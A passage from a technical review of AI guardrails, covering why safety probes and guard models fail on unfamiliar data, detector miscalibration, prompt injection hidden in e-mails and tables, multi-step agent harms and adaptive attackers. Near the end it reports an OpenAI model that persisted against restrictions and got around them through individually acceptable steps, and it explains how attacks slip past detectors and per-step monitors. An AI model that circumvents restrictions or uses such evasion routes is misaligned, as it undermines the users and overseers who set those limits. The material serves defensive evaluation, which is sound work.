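| Old threshold, VSCBench to MSSBench | 1.7% to 13.6% | 3.0% to 18.5% |
| New threshold, set on harmless examples from the new benchmark | 4.2% to 5.1% | 6.4% to 14.4% (averages over four depths) |
| Best threshold, chosen with the test labels | 5% limit | 6.9% to 14.8% (averages over four depths) |
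| Probe trained on the new benchmark | 2.6% to 5.9% | 34.4% to 88.9% |

The new threshold lowered the FPR but did not make the transferred probes better at separating harmful messages from harmless ones. A guardrail that flagged 5% of messages at random would also have an FPR of about 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of the harmful messages. The transferred probes did little better, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67. With the old threshold, one SmolVLM2 probe flagged 67.2% of the harmless examples and 62.5% of the harmful ones. With the new threshold, it flagged 4.2% and 2.8%, so it was still more likely to flag a harmless example than a harmful one.

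This problem is easy to miss. In the study, recalibration counted as successful if a probe's false positive rate (FPR) was between 2% and 10% and its recall was at least 60% of the recall possible with the best threshold. All sixteen recalibrated probes passed, because even the best threshold was nearly useless. A fairer test would compare their recall with that of a probe trained on the new benchmark.

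The 88.9% figure for such probes is too high because many photos appeared in both the training and test data. When the researchers put each photo in only one of the two sets, recall was between 29.9% and 41.3%, which is still at least twice the best average for the transferred probes. The corrected false positive rates were bound to be close to 5% because they were measured on the same harmless examples used to set the new thresholds.

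### What the probes may have learned instead

A probe can do well on a benchmark by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels there but isn't what makes a request harmful. In MSSBench, each of the 578 photos appears with several requests but always has the same label, so a probe can predict the label from the photo alone. Even the photo's file size in bytes was enough to predict every label.

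Other benchmarks have cruder shortcuts. A classifier that used only simple colour statistics reached AUROCs of 0.989 on VLGuard and 1.000 on MMSafeAware. Colours helped little on VSCBench and MSSBench (about 0.59 on both), but probes that used only the model's internal states for the photo reached 0.876 to 0.899 on new photos. Those states contain nothing about the request, because the photo comes first in the input and each position can draw only on earlier ones. Including the request when training a probe raised AUROC in only four of sixteen comparisons, by at most 0.017.

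The text alone can also reveal which request is harmful. The researchers paired each of 198 photos with one harmless and one harmful request, so the photo alone could not distinguish the two. They then replaced every photo with a plain grey image. A Qwen3-VL probe reached an AUROC of 0.965 with the grey images, compared with 0.939 with the real photos. Dropping every pair that contained a word from a list of 80 hazard terms made no real difference, so the phrasing alone must have been enough to separate the requests.

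Shortcuts would explain why the probes failed to transfer, since the features that identify hazardous photos in one collection may not identify them in another. But the evidence is indirect. The researchers tried to measure how much of the failure came from pixel statistics, but found that their calculation had compared two different ranking measures. They leave the cause unresolved.

### One score for two conditions

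To rule out both shortcuts, the researchers built 600 groups of four cases from MSSBench material. Each group has a safe scene and a hazardous one, and each scene is paired with two requests, one to describe the picture and one for help with an action. Only the request for help with the action in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A probe that uses only the photo gives the same score to both cases with the hazardous scene, so it can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. A probe that uses only the text has the same limit.

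At the second of the four depths, probes that read both ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups with Qwen3-VL and 93.0% with SmolVLM2. At the last depth, the figures fell to 83.1% and 55.6%.

A single score can represent "hazardous scene and request to act" by adding the two conditions. If each condition adds one point, the unsafe case scores 2, two of the safe cases score 1 and the last scores 0, so a threshold between 1 and 2 separates the unsafe case from the others. The models may not need anything more complex than this sum. When the researchers encoded the photo and the request separately and trained a probe on the two sets of numbers side by side, the probe still ranked the unsafe case first in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups.

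So the same two models whose probes failed to transfer did contain the information a guardrail needs, and one number could express it. The benchmarks did little to make those probes use it. The study doesn't show whether the probes that combine scene and request would transfer any better, because their test cases all came from one benchmark and the requests to describe a picture came from only eight templates.

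### Adding a slower check

An operator could try to make up for a weak probe with a second, slower check. The study uses a safety pass, which runs the same model again with a prompt about safety and trains another probe on the result. On SmolVLM2, the safety pass takes 223.4 milliseconds per request, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the first probe.

The researchers combined the two in cascades of two kinds. In a confirming cascade, the safety pass runs only on requests that the probe flags, and the guardrail blocks a request only if both flag it. In a screening cascade, the safety pass runs only on requests that the probe lets through, and the guardrail blocks if either check flags the request. The average time per request is

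- *Confirming*: probe time + (share the probe flags) × safety-pass time
- *Screening*: probe time + (share the probe passes) × safety-pass time

The table shows the results for SmolVLM2 on photos that were not in the training data.

| Method | VSCBench: recall / FPR | MSSBench: recall / FPR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 34.9% / 2.4% | 40.3% / 6.7% | 0.2 ms |
| Safety pass alone | 10.1% / 5.4% | 26.0% / 3.3% | 223.4 ms |
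| Confirming cascade | 4.2% / 0.0% | 16.9% / 0.0% | 44.2 to 62.5 ms |
| Screening cascade | 20.6% / 3.6% | 23.4% / 1.1% | 201.7 to 202.9 ms |

The confirming cascade removed the false alarms, but it can't catch anything that either check misses. The screening cascade would catch more than either check alone if the thresholds stayed the same. But the two checks have to share one FPR limit, so each needs a stricter threshold, and recall fell below that of the probe alone. The screening cascade also sent more than 90% of requests to the slow check, so it saved almost no time.

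On Qwen3-VL, the safety pass was the better single check. Its recall was 52.9% on VSCBench and 55.8% on MSSBench, compared with 41.3% and 29.9% for the probe. The cascades still didn't beat it. All of these checks were trained on data from the benchmark they were tested on. Safety passes trained on one benchmark and tested on the other caught only 6.5% to 30.8% of harmful cases, so a second check of this kind is a poor remedy for ranking collapse.

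### Detectors that read only text

Text-only detectors also rank messages less accurately on unfamiliar data, but the evidence points to a partial loss more often than a collapse. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 with four language models when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to between 0.829 and 0.920 when Fomin tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training.

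Part of that drop may come from constant offsets between datasets rather than worse ranking within each one. The AUROC pools the scores of many separately trained probes, each tested on a different dataset, so such offsets would lower it, as in the English and French example.

Shortcuts were available because eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the label right. A separate classifier could identify the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But when Fomin removed fourteen internal features that looked like shortcuts, AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

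*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of shortcuts. The researchers replaced the harmful part of each harmful request but kept the sentence structure, so that a request for a bomb recipe became one for a bread recipe. Their probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these new requests as harmless. After the researchers reworded the new requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests in those datasets are phrased.

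Wang and colleagues also tested probes on unfamiliar datasets. One probe, on a Gemma model, flagged none of the harmful prompts from one dataset but 10.2% of the harmless prompts from another. Those harmless prompts must all have scored higher than every harmful one, so the probe could not have caught any of the harmful prompts at an FPR of 10.2% or less, the range most operators would accept. It may still have scored most harmful prompts above most harmless ones, because its AUROC could be as high as 0.90.

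Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found both threshold shift and a weaker ranking. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, and they reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt held out of training. AUROC was only 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, another benchmark with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench ones. Moving the probes to later models built from the same base had a much smaller effect, changing AUROC on XSTest by between −0.011 and +0.027.

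The same study checked whether the probes might be relying on wording by comparing them with a simple classifier that used only short sequences of characters. The classifier's AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 lower than the probes' on XSTest, but as little as 0.03 lower on OR-Bench. If such a classifier does about as well as a guard model on a test, the guard model's score is little evidence that it detects anything beyond wording.

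### How to tell the two failures apart

An operator can distinguish threshold shift from ranking collapse with a few hundred labelled messages from the new setting:

1. Collect about 400 harmless and 50 harmful messages. The harmful ones should come from user reports or random review. Messages that the guardrail itself flagged have high scores by definition and would make the ranking look better than it is.
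2. Measure TPR and FPR at the current threshold.
3. Compute AUROC and compare it with the value on the old data. With this sample, the margin of error is roughly ±0.09 if AUROC is 0.60 and ±0.04 if it is 0.95, which is enough to tell the two apart.
4. Set a new threshold on half of the harmless messages and measure the FPR on the other half. Then measure the TPR on the harmful messages and compare it with the old TPR at the same FPR.
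5. Repeat the AUROC calculation within each language, source or type of harm that has enough messages.

| AUROC on the new sample | TPR with the new threshold | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as before | About the same as before | Threshold shift | Keep the new threshold |
| Near 0.5 | Close to the FPR | Ranking collapse | Retrain on the new data or use another signal |
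| Lower, but well above 0.5 | Partly restored | Both | Use the new threshold until retraining |
| Low overall, high within each group | Low | Offsets between groups | Set a threshold for each group |
| High | Low | Some harmless messages outscore most harmful ones | Retrain, or accept a higher FPR |

It helps to know what TPR to expect from a given AUROC. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width, the TPR at an FPR of 5% is

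TPR = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.95 gives a TPR of about 75%, 0.84 gives 41% and 0.67 gives 15%. The best transferred probe in the vision-language study had an AUROC of 0.67 and caught 15.3% of the harmful cases, almost exactly as predicted. A TPR far below the predicted value suggests the problem in the last row of the table, which is how MTK missed the SAA attacks despite a high AUROC.

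The sample is large enough for a diagnosis but not for a final threshold.

A failed ranking is harder to repair than to detect. Fomin tried seven standard techniques for making classifiers work on unfamiliar data, and they changed overall accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7.

Changing what the probe reads has worked better. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added an instruction to classify the input after the user's message and read the model's internal state at the end of that instruction. This raised average AUROC on datasets left out of training by up to about four percentage points. In a separate analysis with a Gemma model, AUROC on sources left out of training rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as "malicious" and "benign". The gains were small with a Qwen model, whose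 ranking was already good without the instruction.

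## Kinds of failure the score was never trained to see

Developers train a guard model on examples of the harms they have thought to list. If a message carries some other harm, the model still returns a score, often a low one. A message may score 0.02 because it resembles known harmless messages or only because it resembles no known harmful ones, and the operator can't tell which.

### What a low score means for an unfamiliar message

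If a message has none of the features that a linear probe learned to detect, w·h is close to zero and the score s = w·h + b depends almost entirely on the constant b. With b = −3, the logistic function gives 0.05, and the message passes a guardrail with a threshold of 0.50. With b = 1, it gives 0.73, and the same guardrail blocks the message. Because b comes from the training data, neither number reflects anything about the message.

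Full guard models also have a default of this kind. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on a prompt containing only a space, and then on one containing only the word "unsafe".

| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a blank prompt | Probability of "safe" for the word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |
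| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 29.4% | 9.5% |

The guards' probabilities of "safe" for a blank prompt ranged from 29.4% to 99.5%, even though there was no content to assess. A high probability is correct here because a blank prompt is harmless. But an operator learns little when WildGuard returns 99% "safe" for an unfamiliar message, since it returns about the same for a blank prompt.

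Scoring messages by their likelihood ratio doesn't solve the problem either. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard, whose score is an estimate of that ratio's logarithm:

log P(x|unsafe) − log P(x|safe)

Suppose the two logarithms are −42 and −40 for an ordinary message. Their difference is −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability of "unsafe". For a very strange message of the same length, they might be −402 and −400, which also gives 12%. The much lower values show that the second message is unlike anything in either class, but subtracting one from the other removes that information.

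Guard models can recognise some harms missing from their training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a guard on four risk topics after leaving them out of training. On three of them, the guard did about as well as a version trained on everything, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. This fits the evidence that many harms share a large component inside language models. Copyright violations probably have less of that component than threats do.

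New examples of familiar harms can also be hard to classify. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), every guard model was less accurate on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks. The new prompts may have been harder, but the guards may also have seen some of the public ones in training.

### New harms in live traffic

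*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows the guardrail product of Sangfor, a Chinese security company, from its release in March 2026 until June. Customers' traffic contained three kinds of harm that the guard model had not been trained on. For each, the researchers generated about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, kept the more useful ones and retrained the model.

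| New harm | F1 of the March version | F1 after retraining for that harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could lead to physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 |

The March version caught 42.6% of the harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters could therefore tell the two apart once it was trained on examples.

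The starting figures are low partly because Ming and colleagues chose threats that the March version had let through. Several of the authors work for Sangfor. The categories also depend on the operator's rules. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.9 on territorial sovereignty, but Meta never set out to enforce a rule about it. The low score would still mislead an operator who does have such a rule.

Unfamiliar messages don't always get low scores. When users phrased their requests as role-play, the March version flagged 97.4% of the harmful ones but also 66.9% of the harmless ones. The harmful requests involved familiar kinds of harm in a new form, and the role-play itself seems to have raised the scores.

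One way to look for new harms is to measure unfamiliarity separately. Sangfor's system turns each message into a list of numbers and computes its average distance from the ten nearest training messages:

novelty = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cosine similarity)

A message stands out if it is further from its neighbours than 99% of the training messages are from theirs. Once 30 similar messages stand out, the system sends the group to human reviewers. In practice, though, Sangfor learned of new harms mainly from its customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through.

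A competing method, AdaptiveGuard, retrains only when its detector finds unusual inputs. The detector flagged neither kind of misinformation because only the subject was new and the wording was ordinary, so AdaptiveGuard never learned to catch them.

### Missed attacks with scores near zero

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether detectors of prompt injection are unsure about the attacks they miss. Prompt injection places instructions in text that a chatbot reads, such as an e-mail, to divert it from its task. The paper tested ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters.

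Biswas set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% on 399 harmless direct prompts and then kept it fixed. The tests used direct attacks, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in e-mails and tables. Some hidden instructions inserted harmful text, such as a scam. Others hijacked the chatbot's behaviour without any harmful wording, for example by making it reply in emoji.

| Detector (threshold) | Direct attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Hidden harmful text missed | Hidden hijacking missed |
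|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 (0.028) | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (0.004) | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M (0.021) | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |

The share of attacks missed ranged from 0.01 to 0.97. To measure how certain the detectors were when they missed, Biswas averaged 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. Biswas calls this average (S) "severity", but it does not measure how bad the harm is. Three missed attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005 would give S = 0.997. In every test with at least ten misses, S was between 0.99 and 1.00.

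That result is less striking than it looks. A missed attack by definition scores below the threshold t, so S must be greater than 1 − t. With Prompt Guard's threshold of 0.004, S had to be above 0.996 for every missed attack. Biswas acknowledges this and points out that the missed attacks scored below the thresholds by a factor of two to thirty.

The scores of all attacks, caught and missed, are better evidence because they don't depend on the threshold. On hidden hijacking, the larger Prompt Guard gave the 150 attacks an average score of 0.003. At most one can have scored above 0.5, since two such scores would make the average higher than that. The detector caught 31% of these attacks only because its threshold was very low.

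The detectors already missed 53% to 84% of direct attacks at the original threshold, so the shift to hidden instructions is only part of the problem. The detectors did better on jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks in their training data.

For hidden hijacking, the detectors also could no longer reliably rank attacks above harmless documents (AUROC 0.42 to 0.63), and ProtectAI-v2 wrongly flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents. When Biswas reset the thresholds to a false positive rate of 1% on those documents, the detectors missed 96% to 100% of the hijacking attacks.

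A general-purpose language model, asked whether each text contained an injection, had an AUROC of 0.91 on hidden hijacking but missed 80.5% of the attacks at the threshold set on direct prompts. Biswas attributes this entirely to the threshold, but a new threshold might not help much. If the scores for attacks and harmless texts followed bell curves of equal width, this AUROC would give a TPR of only about 33% at an FPR of 1%, compared with the 19.5% that the model caught.

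The three detectors seem to respond more to harmful wording than to the presence of a hidden instruction. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded hijacking instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside documents. The added length didn't cause the drop, since the score was 0.600 when the instructions were surrounded by 600 characters of meaningless filler, but 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary text. The larger Prompt Guard scored these harmlessly worded instructions at 0.005 or less, with or without a document.

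Many of the missed attacks would have worked. Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two small chatbots, which followed 41% and 43% of them. Attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. Of the successful attacks, ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard had missed 53% to 68%, and the smaller Prompt Guard had missed at least 97%. Nobody had rewritten the attacks in these tests to evade the detectors, as an adaptive attacker would.

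*Confidently Wrong* is a single-author preprint that used small attack sets, with 60 harmful-text attacks and 150 hijacking attacks, all from one public collection. The results are good evidence that these three detectors give some real attacks scores near zero, but the exact rates could be quite different on other documents.

### Why calibration error barely registers these misses

An operator might expect a calibration test to expose such misses. The usual test sorts N messages into bins by score and computes

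calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |c_b − a_b|

where, for each bin b, n_b is the number of messages, c_b is their average score and a_b is the share that are attacks. Biswas proves that m confident misses can add at most m/N to this error.

To see why, let m_b of the missed attacks fall in bin b, and compare the error with what it would be if those messages had been harmless. The scores are the same in both cases, so c_b doesn't change. The share of attacks a_b changes by m_b/n_b, so the gap |c_b − a_b| changes by at most m_b/n_b. After weighting by n_b/N, the change is at most m_b/N, and summing over the bins gives a total change of at most m/N. If none of the missed attacks scores above some small value e, S is at least 1 − e, however many harmless messages there are.

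With m = 10 misses among N = 10,000 messages, the misses add at most 0.001 to the calibration error. Suppose a detector gives every message a score of 0. It misses all ten attacks with total confidence, so S = 1, and its calibration error is 0.001. If it gave every message a score of 0.001 instead, the error would be zero, because 0.001 is the share of messages that are attacks. The detector would still be useless, because it gives attacks the same score as every other message.

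For example, the larger Prompt Guard model was tested on 838 documents, of which 60 (7.2%) were attacks with hidden harmful text. Its calibration error was 0.907 on the attacks but only 0.062 over all the documents. The overall error is close to 7.2% of 0.907, which is 0.065, so the harmless documents diluted the error on attacks almost exactly in proportion to their number.

On attacks alone, the error is the average of 1 − p, so the figure of 0.907 means that the average attack scored 0.093. These low scores don't show that the detector is poorly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated detector can give attacks low scores if they are rare and hard to recognise. With its threshold of 0.004, the detector still missed only 13 of the 60 attacks, though it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents.

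### Calibration of general guard models

Liu and colleagues studied nine guard models on twelve datasets and found poor calibration even without separating attacks from harmless messages. They compared each guard's confidence in its "safe" or "unsafe" verdict with how often the verdict was right. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for chatbot replies (MD-Judge). In the four guards they examined most closely, far more predictions had a confidence above 90% than below it.

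The first Llama Guard had an error of 9.0% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and 68.1% on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The HarmBench set had no harmless messages to dilute the error from confident misses. Biswas describes the same effect in a different kind of guard.

Calibration error can also be high when a guard is usually right. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. That F1 means at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 points of the error. The rest must come from correct verdicts in which WildGuard had too little confidence. Only overconfidence makes a missed attack look safe, but an operator can't tell from the total error how much of it is due to overconfidence.

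Liu and colleagues tried several ways to correct the probabilities. Temperature scaling divides both logits by the same number, which makes confident scores less extreme. It reduced Llama Guard's error on HarmBench only from 68.1% to 66.7%. Contextual calibration treats a guard's answer to a blank prompt as bias and divides it out. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, so the correction multiplies every message's odds of being unsafe by 199. Any message that originally scored above 0.5% is then rated more likely unsafe than safe. WildGuard's error on HarmBench fell from 6.3% to 0.1%, but on OpenAI's dataset it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

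More recently, Lek and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard also gave fewer wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence, though Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking messages. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Some operators send a message to a human reviewer when the guard's confidence is low. This can work on unfamiliar data if the confidence drops, but the workload is hard to predict. In *UniGuard* (2026), a threshold meant to let the guard decide at least 80% of cases by itself let it decide only 34% to 42% on three unfamiliar benchmarks. Reviewers would have handled about 60% of cases instead of 20%. Calibration training kept the guard's share much closer to the target.

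Review based on confidence misses attacks with scores near zero. If reviewers see only messages that score between 0.1 and 0.9, an attack that scores 0.003 never reaches them. Automatic alarms for changes in the scores have a similar weakness. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) warns that a change within one kind of harm may not show up in an overall score.

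### Harm that no single message contains

Some harms depend on more than the text a guardrail classifies. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), models identified only about 14% of harmful advice, and a model with 8 billion parameters did as badly as one with 4 million. They labelled most of the advice safe because it didn't look harmful in isolation. They labelled some of the rest as illegal acts, which a guardrail would still block, so it would let through less than 86%.

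AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as e-mail and file systems, make the problem worse. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes runs in which every action looks safe but the sequence does harm. For example, reading an internal document and sending an e-mail each look safe, but an agent that reads a document containing passwords and then sends an e-mail may be leaking them. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) explains that people can exploit this by dividing a harmful task into parts that each look plausible.

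Small risks can add up even when a guard scores each step correctly. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of causing harm. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes harm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If each step in a 20-step run has a 5% risk of harm, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.50 would allow every step, although the whole run is more likely than not to cause harm. To keep the risk of the run to 5%, each step would need a risk of about 0.26% or less. These figures, like the noisy-OR, assume that the risks of the steps are independent. If they aren't, the total risk for 20 steps at 5% could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

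False alarms accumulate the same way. If a guard checks each of the 20 steps with an FPR of 1% and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of harmless runs. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch small risks at each step will stop a lot of legitimate work.

The password leak is a different problem because no formula applied to the step scores can detect it. Suppose a guard gives 0.01 to reading any document and 0.01 to sending any e-mail. An agent that reads a lunch menu and e-mails it to a friend gets the same two scores as one that reads a file of passwords and e-mails it to a stranger. The maximum, sum and noisy-OR of the scores therefore can't distinguish the two runs, so the guard has to examine the steps together.

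Conversations raise the same difficulty. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) finds that chatbots are much more likely to assist with harm over several turns than in a single exchange. It also notes that a monitor that steps in too readily causes needless refusals.

### Scoring the whole sequence

A single score can be enough to detect harm spread over a conversation, provided the guard model reads the whole conversation and can make use of the earlier messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested this approach with models including Qwen3Guard and a small version of Llama Guard 3. Both were almost perfect on synthetic conversations, but on conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard reached an AUROC of 0.997 while the small Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.695.

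Sequences of actions appear harder for guards built to check text. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared detectors on six benchmarks of agent behaviour, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The strongest open guard model averaged 62.3, while a linear probe trained on the benchmarks averaged 80.7 and more elaborate probes reached 86.2. These fell to 65.7 on benchmarks left out of their training. Most of their advantage therefore came from training on similar examples, and unfamiliar kinds of agent failure remained hard to detect.

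A verdict on the complete sequence may also come too late, since the agent has already acted. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can step in at the right moment. It used 1,139 synthetic runs, each with a first sign of danger and a later point at which the harm would become irreversible. A monitor read each run step by step and decided whether to interrupt. For a perfect interruption, the monitor had to step in between those two points and name the right type of risk.

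The best of the 16 models, GPT-4o, managed this in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models interrupted too late in only 0.44% of runs, but in 46.61% they interrupted too early, before there was any visible reason to stop the agent. Many of the smaller models were reacting to alarming words, and their performance largely collapsed when Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones.

GPT-4o may lead partly because it produced the first version of the benchmark's labels. Human checkers agreed with 90.4% of those labels, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. The models tested are no longer the strongest available. Every run contained a hazard, so the test doesn't measure how often a monitor would interrupt an entirely harmless run.

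At least one developer, OpenAI, has moved from checking single actions to monitoring whole sequences. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, including through steps that each looked acceptable. Existing tests had not captured this behaviour, so OpenAI paused access to the model.

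OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. A false alarm therefore interrupts the user but doesn't end the task.

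OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low-severity. The reruns didn't reproduce the earlier runs exactly, and OpenAI published no detection or false-alarm rates. It said the first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

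## Attackers who adapt to the score

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the guardrail does. Most tests of guard models, including those in *Confidently Wrong*, don't cover adaptive attackers because they use attacks written in advance, often for a different target.

### What a fixed guardrail gives away

An attacker learns from every block or pass which side of the threshold a message fell on. One result reveals little, but the attacker can combine many results as long as the guard model and the threshold stay the same. If the operator also displays the score, the attacker can see whether the last change helped even when the message is blocked.

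A TPR measured on a fixed test set is an average over many attacks, but an attacker needs only one that the guardrail misses. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of attack family A and 20% of family B, and the test set has 900 attacks from A and 100 from B. Its TPR is 87.5%. Once attackers notice that B works better and stop using A, the TPR falls to 20%, even though the guard model and threshold haven't changed. MTK's results on AutoDAN and SAA prompts show that gaps of this size are realistic.

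The Neyman–Pearson argument for a single score also assumes a fixed mix of harmful messages, but an adaptive attacker chooses the mix after the operator has chosen the score. Using several scores doesn't solve this, because the attacker can look for messages that score low on all of them.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

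1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. To keep that chance at 1% over 1,000 attempts, the operator would need a p of about 0.001%, which would be hard to confirm. If N independent attacks all fail, the operator can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/N, so confirming 0.001% would take about 300,000 attacks without a success.

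Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Roughly 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and around 5% to 6% of attackers got through after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate would give 9.5% after 100 attempts. Rounding could explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.057% would round to 0.1% and give 5.5%.

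Rounding matters less in these other results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for two newer ones. The last row of the table comes from the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes Anthropic's tests of models that operate a computer through its screen.

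| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5% to 6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, prompt injection | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, prompt injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.7, computer use (with thinking, no added safeguards) | 0.46% | 200 | 60.2% | 7.1% |

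Every reported figure is below the prediction, and the gap is widest for computer use. That test had fourteen cases with 200 attempts each, or 2,800 in all. A success rate of 0.46% per attempt fits 13 successes, and 7.1% of cases means that attacks succeeded in only one of the fourteen. All 13 successes would then have been in that one case.

Independence fails here because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose 7% of tasks can be broken, with a 1-in-70 chance on each attempt, and the rest cannot. The average success rate on one attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance of breaking a random task within 100 attempts is 5.3%, close to the Gray Swan result for Opus 4.7. With unlimited attempts, that chance would never exceed 7%, whereas the formula for independent attempts approaches 100%. The 7% limit offers operators less reassurance if attackers can choose among targets, because they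 will go for the weak ones, and the operator may not know which those are.

Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker's chance of success is 0.1% on each of the first 50 attempts and 0.5% on each of the next 50, the total chance is 26%, compared with 9.5% if it stays at 0.1% throughout. The published figures can't be used to separate the two effects. In the computer-use test, the single-attempt rate appears to be an average over all 200 attempts, so it already includes the effect of any learning.

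A lower success rate per attempt doesn't always stop a persistent attacker. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking, added safeguards cut single-attempt success in the computer-use test from 12.0% to 6.2%, but the share of the fourteen test cases broken within 200 attempts rose from 42.9% to 64.3%. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, single-attempt success fell from 7.1% to 5.1%, while the share of cases broken rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Anthropic finds that this rise for Opus 4.8 is not statistically significant, since it reflects one extra case that was broken once in 200 attempts. With so few cases, the rise for Sonnet could also be partly chance. Still, the results show no sign that the safeguards protected more cases from an attacker with 200 attempts.

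The safeguards helped much more in a test on web browsing, where attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. With safeguards, the share of environments where at least one attempt worked fell from 78.3% to 12.4% for Opus 4.7 with thinking, and from 46.5% to zero for Opus 4.8 without thinking. But professional testers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to other models. An attacker who adapted to Opus 4.8 might therefore succeed where this fixed set of attacks failed.

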